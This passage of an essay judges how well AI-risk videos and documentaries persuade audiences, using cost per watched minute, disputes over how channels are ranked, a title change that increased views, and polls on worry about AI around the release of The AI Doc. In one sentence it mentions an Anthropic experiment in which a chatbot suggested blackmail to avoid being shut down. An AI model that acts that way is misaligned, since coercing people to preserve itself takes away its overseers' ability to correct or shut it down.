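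Good channels scored about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. By comparison, Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a dollar would buy about 8 minutes of attention through YouTube adverts, 8 through a Super Bowl advert, or 10 by paying people the world's average wage to watch. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the figures for these alternatives mostly aren't adjusted for quality and leave out the cost of making the video. But the gap is also large without any adjustment, since the AI 2027 video produced about 525 minutes of viewing per dollar, using 80,000 Hours' own figures, and the Grok video about 144.

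The rankings are much less reliable. A creator of short videos replied that Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated his viewing time by a factor of ten and overestimated his costs. With his numbers, his score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch accepted that some data might be wrong but defended the cost estimate, which included weeks of the creator's unpaid work. The rankings also depend on opinions about quality. Abramovitch and Chen gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and the audience of Rational Animations, an animated channel, a weight of 4, so a minute watched by Miles's audience counted three times as much, before any judgment of the videos themselves. Abramovitch defended this partly because three people had told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles. That is some evidence of influence, but it came from people who already knew the field.

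A deeper problem is that the formula doesn't measure whether viewers change. Percy, a director of interactive films, objected that it measures views rather than effectiveness. Another commenter, Lucia, wrote that it focuses on people consuming videos rather than on changes in the world. Suppose two videos cost the same and hold each viewer equally long. The first gets a million viewers and raises their estimates of the risk by an average of 0.1 percentage points, while the second gets 200,000 and raises theirs by an average of 2 points. The first looks five times as cost-effective if we count minutes, but the second has four times the total effect on beliefs.

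A new title can change how many people watch a video when the content stays the same. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and it got 10 million views. There is no reason to think the new title made the video's argument more convincing.

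Percy proposed interactive videos that question viewers as they watch. In his own workshops, the share of participants who thought the AI revolution was as important as the evolution of humans rose from about 10% at the start to about 40% by the end. This is a before-and-after result reported by the person who made the workshops, the participants came from places such as Cambridge and the UK Cabinet Office, and they were judging importance, not danger. It is still closer to a measure of persuasion than a view count is. Funders may be treating attention as enough. In its pitch for a fellowship for video creators, Mox called about 120 viewer minutes per dollar "remarkable efficiency".

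### Did national opinion move?

Comparing 2026 polls that asked different questions can give a misleading impression of a sharp rise in worry about AI. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In mid-September, about two-thirds of Americans in another poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*). By the end of the month, 73% expressed concern in another poll (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*). *The AI Doc* arrived on Netflix between the first poll and the last, but these figures don't show that worry nearly tripled around its release, because the first poll asked how likely extinction is and the last asked about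 concern.

Surveys that repeat the same question over time are more informative. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction rose by 10 percentage points between December 2025 and a later survey in 2026.

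That rise represents about 27 million adults. Even if all 106,000 people who saw *The AI Doc* in American cinemas began naming AI because of it, that would explain only 0.04 points. If the film had 2.2 million views in its first week on Netflix, and each was a different American adult who then began naming AI, that would add 0.8 points. The AI 2027 video can't explain much of the rise either, because it already had 8.9 million of its views by December 2025. These estimates leave out later streaming of the film, as well as its trailer and news coverage, which could have reached people who never watched it.

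The split between liberals and conservatives also suggests that something broader than films was shifting opinion. Liberals' concern rose by 19 points while conservatives' hardly changed, and in a poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Liberals may increasingly associate AI with a Republican administration that resists regulating it. Films could have contributed if their viewers were mostly liberal, but there is no exit poll to show whether they were. Either way, AI risk is becoming more divisive than the agreement in Engagious's focus groups suggested.

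### Why the timing can't settle it

While a film is in circulation, people also try new AI products, read about layoffs and hear about accidents. Since Focus Features released *The AI Doc*, a series of AI-driven hacks and other incidents has added to the alarm. The mid-September American poll followed warnings from industry figures, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings in Britain. Comparing opinion in August with opinion in late September would measure the combined effect of all these influences and the film's arrival on Netflix.

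Concern about AI can also lead people to watch a film. Netflix made *AI Gone Wild* because the Hugging Face attack was already a big story, and people who had read about it had a reason to watch. High viewing figures and high concern would then appear together even if the documentary changed nobody's mind.

Comparing viewers with everyone else would only partly solve the problem. Suppose concern rises by 12 points among people who watched a film and by 10 points among those who didn't. The film might not explain the 2-point difference. People who choose a documentary about AI probably follow AI news more closely, so the same hack might have alarmed them more even without the film.

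Tracking concern alone may also miss a film's political effect. In Jain's poll, 25% of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but didn't list it among their two most important issues, while only about 2% thought so and did list it. A film that persuaded some of the 25% to vote on the issue could matter politically without changing the share who expect extinction. Pollsters would need to repeat the question about priorities to detect this.

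A more reliable method would be to invite a random half of a national survey panel to watch *The AI Doc*, then survey both halves a month later. Multiplying the film's average effect on those who watched by the share of the country that has seen it would give a rough estimate of its direct effect on national opinion. For example, if watching raised viewers' estimates of the risk by 5 points, about 54 million Americans would have to see the film to raise the national average by 1 point.
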